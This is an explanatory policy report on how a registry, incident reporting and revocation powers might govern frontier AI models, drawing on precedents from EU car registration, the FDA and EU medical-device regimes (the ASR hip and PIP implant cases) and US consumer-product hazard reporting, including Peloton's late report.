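# Safety registries and automatic reporting for the most capable AI systems: precedents and design questions

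## What a safety registry is, and what it could contain

A safety registry is an official list of products, systems or their makers, with information relevant to safety. The law requires registration. For AI, a developer registers a system, or itself, before the system's release or soon after. Such registries are common in other fields. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites US registers of food facilities, drugs and medical devices, the EU register of chemicals, and a US register of products that contain nuclear material. The debate about AI mainly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. Calls for a national registry of these models go back to at least 2023, and incidents involving AI agents in 2026 turned the question of who must be told about such events into a practical one.

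A safety registry has three parts. The first is a list from which an authority can learn which products exist and who is responsible for each. The second is data the authority receives about how a product behaves in use after it is listed. The third is some way for the authority to withdraw or narrow permission when something goes wrong.

### The example of a car

In the European Union, a car's number plate corresponds to an entry in a national register. *Council Directive 1999/37/EC* (1999) defines registration as an authorisation for a vehicle to enter road traffic, which involves identifying the vehicle and giving it a serial number. Each member state must keep an electronic record of every vehicle on its territory, including the make, type, identification number, holder's name and outcome of the periodic roadworthiness tests.

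EU law has required a device called eCall in all new types of cars and vans since March 2018. In a serious crash, sensors such as the airbag's trigger the device, which dials the emergency number 112, opens a voice line and sends the time, exact position and direction of travel. According to the European Commission's page *The interoperable EU-wide eCall*, the SIM card stays dormant at all other times, so nobody can use it to track a motorist.

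The European Union's *Directive 2014/45/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) bases the consequences of a roadworthiness test on how serious the car's defects are. A car with only minor defects passes, though the defects still need repair. A car with major defects fails, but its owner may keep driving it for a limited period before a retest, which must take place within two months. If the defects are dangerous, the authority may suspend the car's use on public roads until a new test shows that it is safe. The car stays on the register during the suspension, so the owner need not register it again. Member states may also allow a suspended car to be driven, but only between a garage and a test centre. Cancelling the registration, by contrast, ends the car's authorisation for road use, and the cancellation is permanent if the car has been scrapped.

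Even under this mature arrangement, inspectors still miss some unsafe vehicles on EU roads (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The EU is revising the rules on both registration and testing.

### Registration and licensing

A licence is permission that an authority must grant before an activity may begin, while registration may require only a filing. Under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, for instance, a person who agrees to act for a foreign principal has ten days to register with the Department of Justice. The department does not judge whether the person is fit for the work. Acting without registering is still illegal, and a wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison.

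Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, distinguish licensing from registration by burden and purpose. A licensing body reviews and deliberates before it lets anyone start, often to maintain a minimum standard of quality, while registration lets a government monitor an activity and respond to adverse events. They add that the distinction is often unclear, because some regimes with "registration" in their name work as licences. Car registration is one example, since EU law defines it as an authorisation. Whether the authority can refuse is a better test of whether a regime is a licence than the regime's name.

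The distinction matters for withdrawal, because removing a model from a list changes nothing if its developer may continue without an entry. Most of the AI proposals that Guha and colleagues reviewed address this by banning the operation or use of unregistered models. Under such a ban, an entry amounts to permission, even if no official has examined the filing.

Revocation means that the authority or body that issued a registration, certificate or permit ends it. Downgrading narrows what a certificate or permit allows, for example by limiting users, places or functions, without ending it. The suspended car on its way to the test centre has this kind of narrowed permission. For an AI model, an authority might limit access to vetted customers or order the developer to switch off the model's ability to run code. Both measures depend on the developer running the model on computers it controls.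 People who have already downloaded the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) can keep using it.

People disagreed from the start about how much power a registry should have. In a 2023 US Senate hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham wanted "an agency that issues a license and can take it away". Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) quotes this remark and includes a warning that such an agency and its standards could take years to set up. McKernon and colleagues want a registry without licences or mandatory safety standards because, they argue, methods for testing the safety of AI were too immature in 2024 for an authority to enforce them with confidence. They accept that a government could later add licensing to the registry.

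### Telemetry, incident reports and audits

Telemetry is data that a running system records and sends automatically, without anyone deciding each time to report. The eCall device is a very narrow form of it, with one trigger and a few pieces of data, which go to the emergency service rather than the authority that regulates cars. A second device in the same car is used for supervision. According to the European Environment Agency, new cars have had to carry a meter for real-world fuel or electricity use since 2021, and the European Commission monitors the readings to see whether the official laboratory values remain representative. In Norway, workshops read the meters of cars with combustion engines at the roadworthiness test, so the data is recorded automatically but not sent automatically. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration's *Collection of actual fuel consumption data* describes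 this as a form of market supervision of manufacturers. For an AI developer, the equivalent data might be counts of blocked requests, or alerts from the software that monitors an agent at work.

An incident report is an account, written by a person or organisation, of an event that caused harm or could have done so. Because somebody has to notice the event, judge that it matters and write it down, the report can explain causes that no sensor detects, but it also depends on the writer's candour. The report also needs to identify the AI system involved. Guha and colleagues point out that without registered names, a regulator may struggle to tell whether two reports concern the same system, which developer to contact, or whether the system is still in use.

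In an audit, an independent party examines whether a developer does what the law or its own published rules require. The closest equivalent in the car example is the roadworthiness test. Audits matter to a registry because an authority cannot confirm much of what developers file by reading it, and may lack the power or staff to inspect. The Stanford HAI brief favours incident reporting and third-party audits under government oversight because they would let a government learn about risks and check companies' claims without drastically increasing its own capacity.

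The registry entry that McKernon and colleagues propose covers the developer's identity, the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, its general architecture and hardware, and whether outsiders can download it. It also covers the model's security, its functions, the results of the developer's own tests and the methods for monitoring it after release. Developers would confirm or correct each entry twice a year.

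### Developer, model, system and deployment

The unit of registration is whatever gets its own entry. For AI, it could be a developer, a model, a system or a deployment. A developer is the company that trains a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses "model" to mean the weights and the source code. A system adds the interface through which customers reach the model and its connections to other models and programs, but the paper cautions that there is no common agreement on where a model stops and a system starts. A deployment is one system in one use, such as a hospital's assistant for sorting patients' messages.

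A single model can underlie thousands of products. If a registry requires an entry for each deployment, one fault in the model may look like thousands of separate problems, and the authority may receive more filings than it can handle. Guha and colleagues noted that Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, already held more than 120,000 of them, and that registering even a small share could overwhelm a registry's staff. Registering models instead of deployments keeps the list short, but it leaves out whatever a product's builder adds, including access to tools.

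Updates raise a similar difficulty, because developers would file constantly if every new version counted as a new model, and entries would gradually become outdated if none did. The European Commission's guidelines treat a developer's later versions as the same model throughout its life. An outside company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original's computing power, and its duties cover only the modification, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. McKernon and colleagues would instead group models into families and require full information only on the most capable member in each measurable respect.

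*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating developers rather than individual models. By its count, only five to ten US firms build frontier systems, and a law could identify them by their annual spending on AI research or computing, whatever techniques they use. Rules for companies can also cover risks that don't come from a particular model, such as an employee sabotaging safety-critical systems. But incident reports have to identify a product, which a list of companies alone wouldn't include. A registry can list both, with each developer's models under its entry.

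### Training compute and the 10^26 line

A law needs a test for which models or companies fall into its strictest tier. The usual test is a training compute threshold, under which a legal duty applies once training uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A threshold of 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros) refers to total operations over the whole of training, not operations per second. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations if it runs for a week at its rated speed. At that rate, reaching 10^26 would take more than half a million such chips running for a week, or about 10,000 running for a year.

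A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses 10^26 and places further duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

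Training compute is attractive as a measure mostly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training starts and calculate it easily afterwards, and the company that rents out the computers can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Compute also rises with cost, so a threshold based on it spares small firms. And it bears some relation to danger, because researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well the model performs. The alternatives tend to become available too late for a first filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists thresholds based on the developer's size, the cost of the model, its test scores, or its number of commercial users. Test scores exist only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release.

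However, compute is a crude measure of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes it as a less direct proxy for risk than capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy. Three developments have made compute an even less reliable measure.

One is later training, the refinement that follows a model's initial training on a huge body of text. It used to take about 1 percent of the total compute, but by 2025 industry observers put its share at 10 to 20 percent. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to reason before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that the much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics while almost certainly staying under 10^26 operations. SB 53 counts later training towards its threshold, but Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made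 after the main run can be worth 5 to 20 times as much compute as the original training, so adding up the operations understates their effect.

The compute needed for a given level of capability also falls each year, by a factor of between 3 and 60 according to estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026). At the low end, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 10^24 in four years. At the high end, it would take less than 3 × 10^22 in two years, or about 150 A100 chips running for a week. This range is too wide for a legislature to set a schedule in advance for lowering the compute threshold.

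A model can also become more capable after training if it has software tools or more computing time to work on each question, and neither counts toward the total computing used in training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute thresholds and found that none imposes a duty based on the computing used while a model runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies distillation as another gap, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one and can approach its abilities at far lower cost.

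How to count compute is itself open to argument. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count should include compute used to generate artificial training data, or compute used in runs that crashed and had to restart. Two states with the same threshold could count differently, and a developer near the threshold has an incentive to choose the method that favours it.

A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, so models that are no longer near the frontier will come to exceed the threshold, and Heim and Koessler would raise it if such models prove harmless. They defend compute only as a first filter for deciding which developers the authority looks at, with tests of the model itself determining what the developer must do. Most of the objections don't apply to this more limited use, though the filter still misses small, capable models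 that fall below the threshold. California's legislature acknowledged this problem in *California SB 53* (2025), finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. The state's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains.

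### Three questions for any registry

Regimes for cars, medical devices and AI models differ in almost every detail, but the same three questions apply to each. What goes on the registry, and who puts it there? What data are reported afterwards, and who sees them? What happens after a violation?

There is no settled view on who should see the data in an AI registry. McKernon and colleagues would keep most of it confidential, because training details have commercial value and could help others build a dangerous model. But a public list lets customers and researchers spot what officials miss.

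The same proposal would punish violations with fines set as a percentage of annual turnover. It would also require third-party users to check that a model is on the register, so an unregistered developer would lose sales as well. Penalties written into law may still have little effect if officials don't enforce them. US law requires the sponsors of clinical trials to report their results to a federal database, and violators can be fined thousands of dollars a day. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55 percent of the sampled trials had broken the reporting rules, and officials had avoided punishing anyone.

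## Medical devices: registration, injury reports and withdrawn certificates

Medical devices have had all three parts of a safety registry for decades: lists of makers and products, reports of harm after sale, and powers to stop sales. The category runs from bandages to pacemakers and now includes well over a thousand AI products. In the United States a federal agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether riskier devices may go on sale, while in the European Union private certifiers decide. Both systems let faulty implants reach many thousands of patients in the 2000s. The best early warning about one of those implants came from another kind of registry, which records joint replacement operations across Australia.

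### A hip implant in the US system

A company that makes artificial hips must register its factory with the FDA, renew the registration every year and list the devices it makes there. Registration is only a filing, and FDA rules forbid companies from presenting it as a sign of official approval.

Permission to sell is separate, and how a maker gets it depends on the device's risk. Most low-risk devices need no permission. For most medium-risk devices, the maker seeks 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law, by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the maker normally has to show in clinical studies that the device is safe and effective. *Out of joint* (Cohen, 2011), an investigation of a failed hip implant for the medical journal BMJ, reported that about 90 percent of devices took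 the 510(k) route at the time.

That hip went through both routes because DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold two versions of its articular surface replacement, or ASR. The ASR XL replaced the whole joint. The FDA cleared it through 510(k) because it resembled existing hips, and it went on sale. The resurfacing version capped the top of the thighbone instead of replacing it. The FDA regarded this as a new technique and asked for a clinical study. Cohen reports that 4.9 percent of patients in the study's resurfacing group had a fracture within two years. DePuy eventually withdrew its application, so the resurfacing version did not gain approval.

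Since the 2010s, US devices have also carried a unique device identifier, usually printed as a barcode. One part, the device identifier, gives the maker and model, and the maker enters it in a public FDA database. The other part gives details such as the batch or serial number. With both parts on file, a hospital can find every patient who received a hip implant from a faulty batch, and anyone reporting an injury can name the exact model.

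Once the hip is in use, its maker must tell the FDA within 30 calendar days of learning that the hip may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that harmed nobody but would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has singled out that type of event.

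Under the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, hospitals and nursing homes have ten working days to report an event, but they must tell the agency only about deaths. They report serious injuries to the manufacturer and do not have to report malfunctions. Doctors' offices are exempt. Most of what the FDA learns therefore comes through the company that made the device. To encourage candour, the rules let a company file a report without admitting that its device caused the event.

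The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The FDA receives more than two million reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. It removes trade secrets and personal details before publishing them. Each record has fields for the device identifier, the type of event, the device problem code, the patient problem code and a narrative.

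In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single platform meant to replace seven databases for drugs, devices, foods and other products. The agency planned to retire MAUDE by the end of May, but The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) still drew on it in August. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) explains that reporting duties stay the same. The new platform should make it much easier for outsiders to search and chart device reports.

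If the hip proves faulty, the maker usually starts a recall, either on its own initiative or after the FDA points out a problem. The FDA can also formally request a recall or order one. A recall may consist of a repair, a new label or a warning. RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices* notes that people don't always have to stop using a recalled product or send it back. Recalls are common even among devices that went through the strictest review. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes a study in which more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices that the FDA approved over a ten-year period later had serious recalls. The recalled devices had no consistent characteristics that would have let reviewers identify them beforehand, which is a reason to invest in monitoring after sale.

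### Europe's private certifiers and a shared database

In the EU, the maker of an artificial hip applies to a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices, and pays it for the work. The notified body examines the company's quality system and technical documents. If satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for up to five years, and the maker can then put the CE mark on the hip and sell it throughout the EU. Makers of the simplest devices declare for themselves that their devices meet the rules. National authorities oversee the notified bodies and police the market, but they don't normally approve individual devices.

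DePuy's hip passed this check without tests in patients, which the rules in force in 2003 didn't require for such an implant. The company relied instead on machines that simulate walking. The British notified body BSI assessed the results, and its assessment allowed the hip to be sold in Europe. Only the company and BSI held the file, so the public couldn't see the results. Australia's regulator then relied on BSI's evaluation to enter the hip in its own register, according to the Parliament of Australia's *High revision rates*, the report of a Senate inquiry.

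For most of this period the EU had no public database of the devices on sale. EUDAMED, the European Database on Medical Devices, is meant to supply one, and it has arrived in stages. Of its six modules, the European Commission declared four fully functional in November 2025, and their use became mandatory on 28 May 2026, as TÜV NORD's *EUDAMED mandatory use of first four modules from May 28 2026* explains. They cover:

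- manufacturers, importers and other companies with legal duties
- devices and their unique identifiers
- notified bodies, their certificates and decisions about those certificates
- market surveillance, a module that only the authorities use, according to BASG's *Mandatory use of the first four modules of EUDAMED* (2025), an announcement by the Austrian regulator

Makers had until 28 November 2026 to register devices that were already on the market, according to DNV's *EUDAMED mandatory use*.

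EUDAMED's two remaining modules will cover clinical studies and vigilance, the EU's term for incident reporting. Manufacturers already have to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days. The limit is ten days after a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and two days if the threat to public health is serious. These deadlines are shorter than most of the American ones. The EU still lacks a public collection of the reports comparable to MAUDE, so a patient can now look up a device's certificate in EUDAMED but not the injuries linked to it.

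### How a patient registry caught the ASR hip

The Australian Orthopaedic Association's National Joint Replacement Registry records hip and knee replacements by patient and by model. It judges a model mainly by revision, a further operation to replace or remove part of the artificial joint. Revision misses patients who live with pain and never have a second operation, but nobody can dispute whether an operation took place. The registry calls a model an outlier if its revision rate is more than twice that of all others in its class combined and the difference is statistically significant, as its director explains in Graves (2011), *What is happening with hip replacement?*

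Surgeons in Australia first used the resurfacing version of the ASR in 2003 and the total hip in 2004. The registry raised concerns about the resurfacing version in its 2006 annual report, although the difference was not yet significant. In October 2007 it identified the device as an outlier. Just over 5 percent of patients had needed a revision within two years, compared with the roughly 1 percent a year that doctors would expect.

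The company had already agreed with the regulator in September 2007 to supply the resurfacing hip only to specially trained surgeons and to warn those who had been using it. This was in effect a voluntary downgrade. Use of the implant then fell sharply. By May 2008, according to a timeline from the Parliament of Australia, 15 surgeons had given it up rather than retrain, and 16 meant to continue.

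The problem with the total hip took longer to detect. In October 2008 the registry found a high revision rate only where surgeons had combined the cup with one type of stem, the part that sits inside the thighbone. A year later the rate was high with every stem. From September 2008 to July 2009 the regulator reviewed whether its procedure for flagged implants was fair, and it did not take up the implants newly flagged in 2008 until 2009. DePuy withdrew both versions from Australia in December 2009 and recalled them worldwide in August 2010, nearly three years after the registry first identified one of them as an outlier. By then about 93,000 people had received one, including some 5,500 in Australia.

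De Steiger, Hang and colleagues (2011), researchers at the registry, later compared the ASR with other hips. The total hip, used in 4,406 operations, had a five-year revision rate of 9.3 percent, against 3.4 percent for all other conventional hips. For the resurfacing version, used in 1,167 operations, the figures were 10.9 and 4.0 percent. The total hip did worse even than other metal-on-metal hips, which suggested that the design was at fault and not just the material. Its failures also accelerated, and Graves reports a cumulative revision rate of 13.6 percent by six years.

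The registry warned DePuy and the Australian regulator 17 times between 2007 and 2009, according to Cohen. DePuy replied that surgeons were still learning the technique and were positioning the implant badly. The registry could test this explanation because it also recorded who had operated. It found that surgeons who did many of the operations had the same failure rates as those who did few. Yet internal documents show that the company told its sales representatives to keep marketing the hip.

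The delay also occurred despite contact between governments. In October 2007, Australia's regulator used an existing notification channel to tell its foreign counterparts what the company intended to do about the resurfacing hip. But a notice that a company is restricting sales in one country does not oblige other countries to act. DePuy began the worldwide recall after data from the registry in England and Wales confirmed the problem, showing that 12 to 13 percent of patients had needed revisions within five years.

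### Why a count of failures needs a count of use

The same comparison could not have been made with MAUDE, because it collects reports of failures, and a count of failures is of little use until it is divided by the number of devices in use (the denominator problem). At the Australian five-year rates, 1,167 ASR resurfacing hips would lead to about 127 revisions, while 30,000 ordinary hips would lead to about 1,020. Someone who saw only the reports might conclude that the ordinary hip was eight times as dangerous, although the risk to each patient who had one was less than a third as high.

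A hip implanted last month has had little time to fail, so dividing a new model's failures by its sales makes the model look safe. De Steiger and colleagues avoided this by using the Kaplan–Meier method. It calculates the risk of failure in each period from only those patients whose implants have lasted to the start of that period and whom the registry is still following, then combines these risks into a cumulative rate. The method needs a date for every implantation, including the great majority that never cause problems.

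The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns users against calculating rates from the reports or using them to compare devices, because there is no count of how often each device is used, many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and nobody has verified that the device caused the harm. Reports may also increase only because a company has become more honest or a newspaper has written about the product.

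A registry of operations avoids most of these problems because a surgeon records the first operation before anyone knows how it will turn out, and records a revision whatever its cause, so nobody has to suspect the device. That made a difference in the ASR case. One British surgeon told Cohen that some colleagues with ties to DePuy noticed problems with the hip and quietly stopped using it without reporting them. However, somebody must collect data on every patient, which is feasible for hips but would be much harder for thermometers. Injury reports remain useful for rare or strange events that a registry tracking one fixed outcome would miss.

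### Reports that the public could not see

From 1997, under a programme called alternative summary reporting, the FDA let some manufacturers report certain events in a quarterly spreadsheet instead of filing a separate report on each one. The agency granted 108 of these exemptions, according to MedTech Dive. They covered events that the FDA considered well known and well understood, and excluded deaths, except for certain ones among patients with surgical heart valves. The spreadsheets didn't fit the format of the MAUDE database, so the FDA didn't publish them for two decades.

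The FDA did this for efficiency, because its reviewers learn little from repeated reports of a familiar fault. But surgeons and patients also use the public record, and they couldn't see how common the fault was. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* found that the FDA accepted more than 190,000 injury reports and 45,000 malfunction reports in this form in the first nine months of 2018, when it was already winding the programme down. The agency ended the programme in June 2019, after press investigations, and released more than six million records. These included reports on breast implants, for which disclosures eventually revealed more than 350,000 apparent injuries, according to *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ).

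Summary reporting continues in a more limited form. Since 2018, manufacturers have been able to report malfunctions, but not injuries, in quarterly summaries for about 5,600 types of device, or 87 percent of all types, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*. These summaries do appear in MAUDE, but one entry can represent a hundred or more events, so counting entries understates the number of events.

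The FDA also kept granting other exemptions without publishing them. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing* (Kenner, 2026) describes a BMJ study of the resulting summaries. In 57 percent of them, the manufacturer described an event without naming any problem with the device or its use, and in 38 percent it chose "insufficient information" as the problem. Eleven percent of all the summaries, including some with those faults, wrongly listed only one event, so nearly 12,000 events went uncounted.

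Nearly 30 percent of the ordinary reports that MAUDE received between September 2019 and December 2022, more than a million, were late or had missing or invalid dates (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). An authority that sets a reporting deadline also has to check that reports have valid dates and arrive on time.

### The PIP implants and the limits of certification

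A manufacturer can also lie to its certifier. In 1997, the German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. Within a few years, PIP was filling most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its documents.

TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. Before the inspectors came, employees removed the industrial silicone and prepared false records. The inspectors never examined the implants or the company's purchase records, which would have shown how little approved gel it was buying. French authorities uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. In 2013 a French court sentenced the founder,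 Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

Courts spent years considering whether TÜV Rheinland should have noticed. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the law then in force placed no general duty on a notified body to make surprise visits, test products or read business records. However, a notified body did have to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. French courts later found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

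The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 closed part of the gap. Notified bodies must now audit manufacturers every year, arrive unannounced at least once every five years, and test samples. The manufacturer still chooses and pays its notified body, which therefore still has a commercial reason not to look too hard. A public inspector has no such reason. An FDA inspection of PIP's factory in 2000 led to a warning letter about serious manufacturing faults, although it concerned the company's saline implants and came before most of the fraud.

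### What happens to the certificate, and to devices already in use

Under the 2017 regulation, a notified body that finds a manufacturer in breach must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the manufacturer corrects the breach by a deadline the body sets. The response must be proportionate, and the notified body must give its reasons. A suspended certificate stops applying for a time and can be reinstated. A restriction narrows the certificate, for example by removing one model or one medical use from its scope, and a withdrawal ends it. The notified body enters these decisions in EUDAMED, along with any refusal to certify, so that a manufacturer can't easily hide a failed assessment from the next notified body it approaches.

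National authorities have separate powers over the product. They can order a manufacturer to correct a device, restrict its sale, withdraw it or recall it, and they don't have to wait for the notified body. Under EU law, withdrawal keeps devices that are still in the supply chain from reaching users, while recall aims to bring back devices that users already have.

Withdrawing a certificate therefore blocks new sales but does not by itself remove devices already in hospitals or patients. Even a recall has limited effect on implants, because removing them requires surgery, which has its own risks. After the PIP fraud, the French government recommended in December 2011 that about 30,000 women have their implants removed as a precaution, but British experts who reviewed much the same evidence advised against routine removal. Authorities may also need to keep a withdrawn product available. When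 DePuy withdrew the ASR from Australia, the regulator let some components stay on sale so that surgeons could replace part of a hip implant without removing all of it.

### AI-enabled devices

By September 2026, the FDA's public list of authorised AI-enabled devices had more than 1,600 entries (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Radiology has more of them than any other field. Most are programs with a narrow task, such as marking a possible stroke on a scan, and most reached the market through 510(k) clearance.

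Similarity to an earlier product is weak evidence that a program helps patients. Lunde (2026) reports in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices on the market by 5 December 2025 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been studied for outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. The count would miss unregistered trials, but the gap between devices marketed and devices tested is very wide.

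AI also fits poorly into a system that authorises a fixed product, because developers want to retrain their models on new data. Normally a significant change to a device needs a new application. Since a change in the law in 2022, a maker can instead agree future changes with the FDA in advance, in a "predetermined change control plan". The plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The maker of a stroke detector might plan to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner, and commit to releasing the new version only if it misses no more strokes than the old one on a specified test set. If the update meets those terms, the maker can release it without a new application. A significant change outside the plan, such as detecting tumours as well, still needs one.

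This is a practical way to decide when an updated model counts as a new one, and it works because both sides can define beforehand what better performance means. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general-purpose model, which has thousands of uses and no single test of success.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6 percent, were recalled a total of 182 times, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, so the faults often showed up early in use. The study counts only problems that led to a recall, so it may miss programs that are wrong slightly too often.

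MAUDE is poorly suited to finding such a program. Babic and colleagues, in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), could link only 943 reports to the 823 AI devices in their sample, which were cleared between 2010 and 2023. They argue that the reporting form suits hardware that breaks. An AI program may run without malfunctioning and still become less accurate because a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data, or because medical practice has changed. A doctor who sees one wrong result can't tell whether it is an ordinary error or a sign that the model has become less accurate. Detecting a decline requires comparing many results with the correct answers.

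The codes that reporters choose from add to the difficulty. In FDA counts for April to August 2026, "Computer Software Problem" appears 11,850 times, and a code meaning that no suitable term was available appears 15,295 times. None of the forty most frequent codes mentions AI. A reporter could easily file a missed stroke under "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings", which has almost 157,000 entries and would also cover a faulty glucose meter.

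Generative AI, which produces text or images instead of a fixed type of result, will make these faults harder to define. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

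## Consumer products: hazard reports and public databases

No US agency approves a treadmill or a baby carrier before it goes on sale, and the country has no general register of consumer products. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency responsible for household goods, therefore relies heavily on reports made after products are sold. Companies must report hazards to the CPSC, which keeps most of what they file confidential. Consumers, doctors and officials can also file reports, which the agency publishes with the manufacturer's name without guaranteeing their accuracy.

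### The duty to report within 24 hours

Under CPSC guidance, manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must report a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, any product that creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, and any product that breaks a safety rule. They must also report certain choking incidents involving toys and games, and manufacturers and importers must report some lawsuits. The duty to report applies even if the product has not hurt anyone.

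A company must report within 24 hours of obtaining such information. If it is truly unsure whether the information is reportable, it may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. After that, the agency presumes that the company knows everything a diligent investigation would have revealed, so a company cannot avoid the duty to report by not investigating.

The agency advises companies to report when in doubt, and many reports lead to no corrective action. A company does not have to report if it knows that another firm has already given the agency adequate information, but confidentiality rules generally prevent the agency from telling the company that another firm has done so.

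A company that knowingly fails to report can face capped civil penalties and, in some cases, criminal penalties. A company is treated as knowing what a reasonable person would have known after taking due care.

### Peloton's late report

Between September 2018 and April 2021, Peloton sold about 125,000 Tread+ treadmills in the United States. The moving belt could pull children, pets and objects under the rear of the machine. According to CPSC's settlement notice, *Peloton Interactive, Inc* (2023), the company began receiving reports of such incidents in December 2018. It started moving a warning label to the rear of the treadmill and considered adding a guard there, but it did not tell the agency.

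On 3 March 2021 Peloton learned that a six-year-old child had died under a Tread+ treadmill, and it reported the hazard to the Consumer Product Safety Commission the next day. By then there had been more than 150 reports of people, pets or objects going under the machine, including the death and 13 injuries. Peloton left some customers' contact details out of its filing, so the agency had to subpoena that information. Peloton recalled the treadmill on 5 May. The agency alleged that Peloton delivered another 38 of the recalled treadmills over the next few months.

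In January 2023 Peloton agreed to pay $19.065 million without admitting a violation: $16.025 million for late reporting and $3.04 million for the 38 treadmills, or $80,000 each. It also had to run a compliance programme and file sworn annual reports on it for five years. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *CPSC's Civil Penalty Settlement with Peloton Has a Big Number* (2023) that the law allowed no larger penalty for late reporting in that period. The late-reporting penalty was about 3 percent of the retail value of all the recalled treadmills, which was roughly $537 million. Such a penalty may be a weak reason to report early for a company that fears having to refund every customer.

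Another treadmill company, Johnson Health Tech Trading, received even more complaints before it reported a hazard. Between March 2018 and October 2022, it received at least 874 reports of treadmills that stopped or changed speed unexpectedly, including 71 reports of injury. It agreed to pay $16.875 million in August 2026, nearly four years after its recall, according to CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026). The company had changed its production twice in 2021 to reduce the hazard, without reporting the hazard to CPSC. Peloton had also worked on a remedy before it reported. An authority might therefore learn of hazards sooner if companies had to report safety-related design changes as well as injuries.

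Penalties for late reporting have been rare. The Los Angeles Times (2021) counted one civil fine in 2018, two in 2019, none in 2020 and one in the first months of 2021.

### How a report reaches SaferProducts.gov

Congress ordered the CPSC in 2008 to create a public database of harm from consumer products, and the agency opened SaferProducts.gov in March 2011. Consumers, government agencies, health professionals, child service providers and public safety bodies can file reports. The U.S. Code sets out the procedure:

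1. The person filing describes the product and the harm or risk, names the manufacturer, and gives contact details. They also confirm that the report is accurate to the best of their knowledge and consent to publication.
2. The agency sends the report to the manufacturer within five business days where practicable. It withholds the person's name and contact details unless they agree in writing to share them.
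3. The manufacturer can comment, ask the agency to remove trade secrets, or object that the report is materially inaccurate.
4. The agency publishes the report by the tenth business day after sending it to the manufacturer, along with any comment that the manufacturer wants to make public.

A report therefore normally appears about three weeks after someone files it. If the manufacturer objects to its accuracy before then, the agency must delay publication for up to five more days. Congress added this automatic delay in August 2011, five months after the database opened. If the agency agrees with the objection, it can leave out the inaccurate information, correct it or add a correction. A manufacturer can also object after publication, and the agency must correct or remove the information within seven business days of finding it inaccurate.

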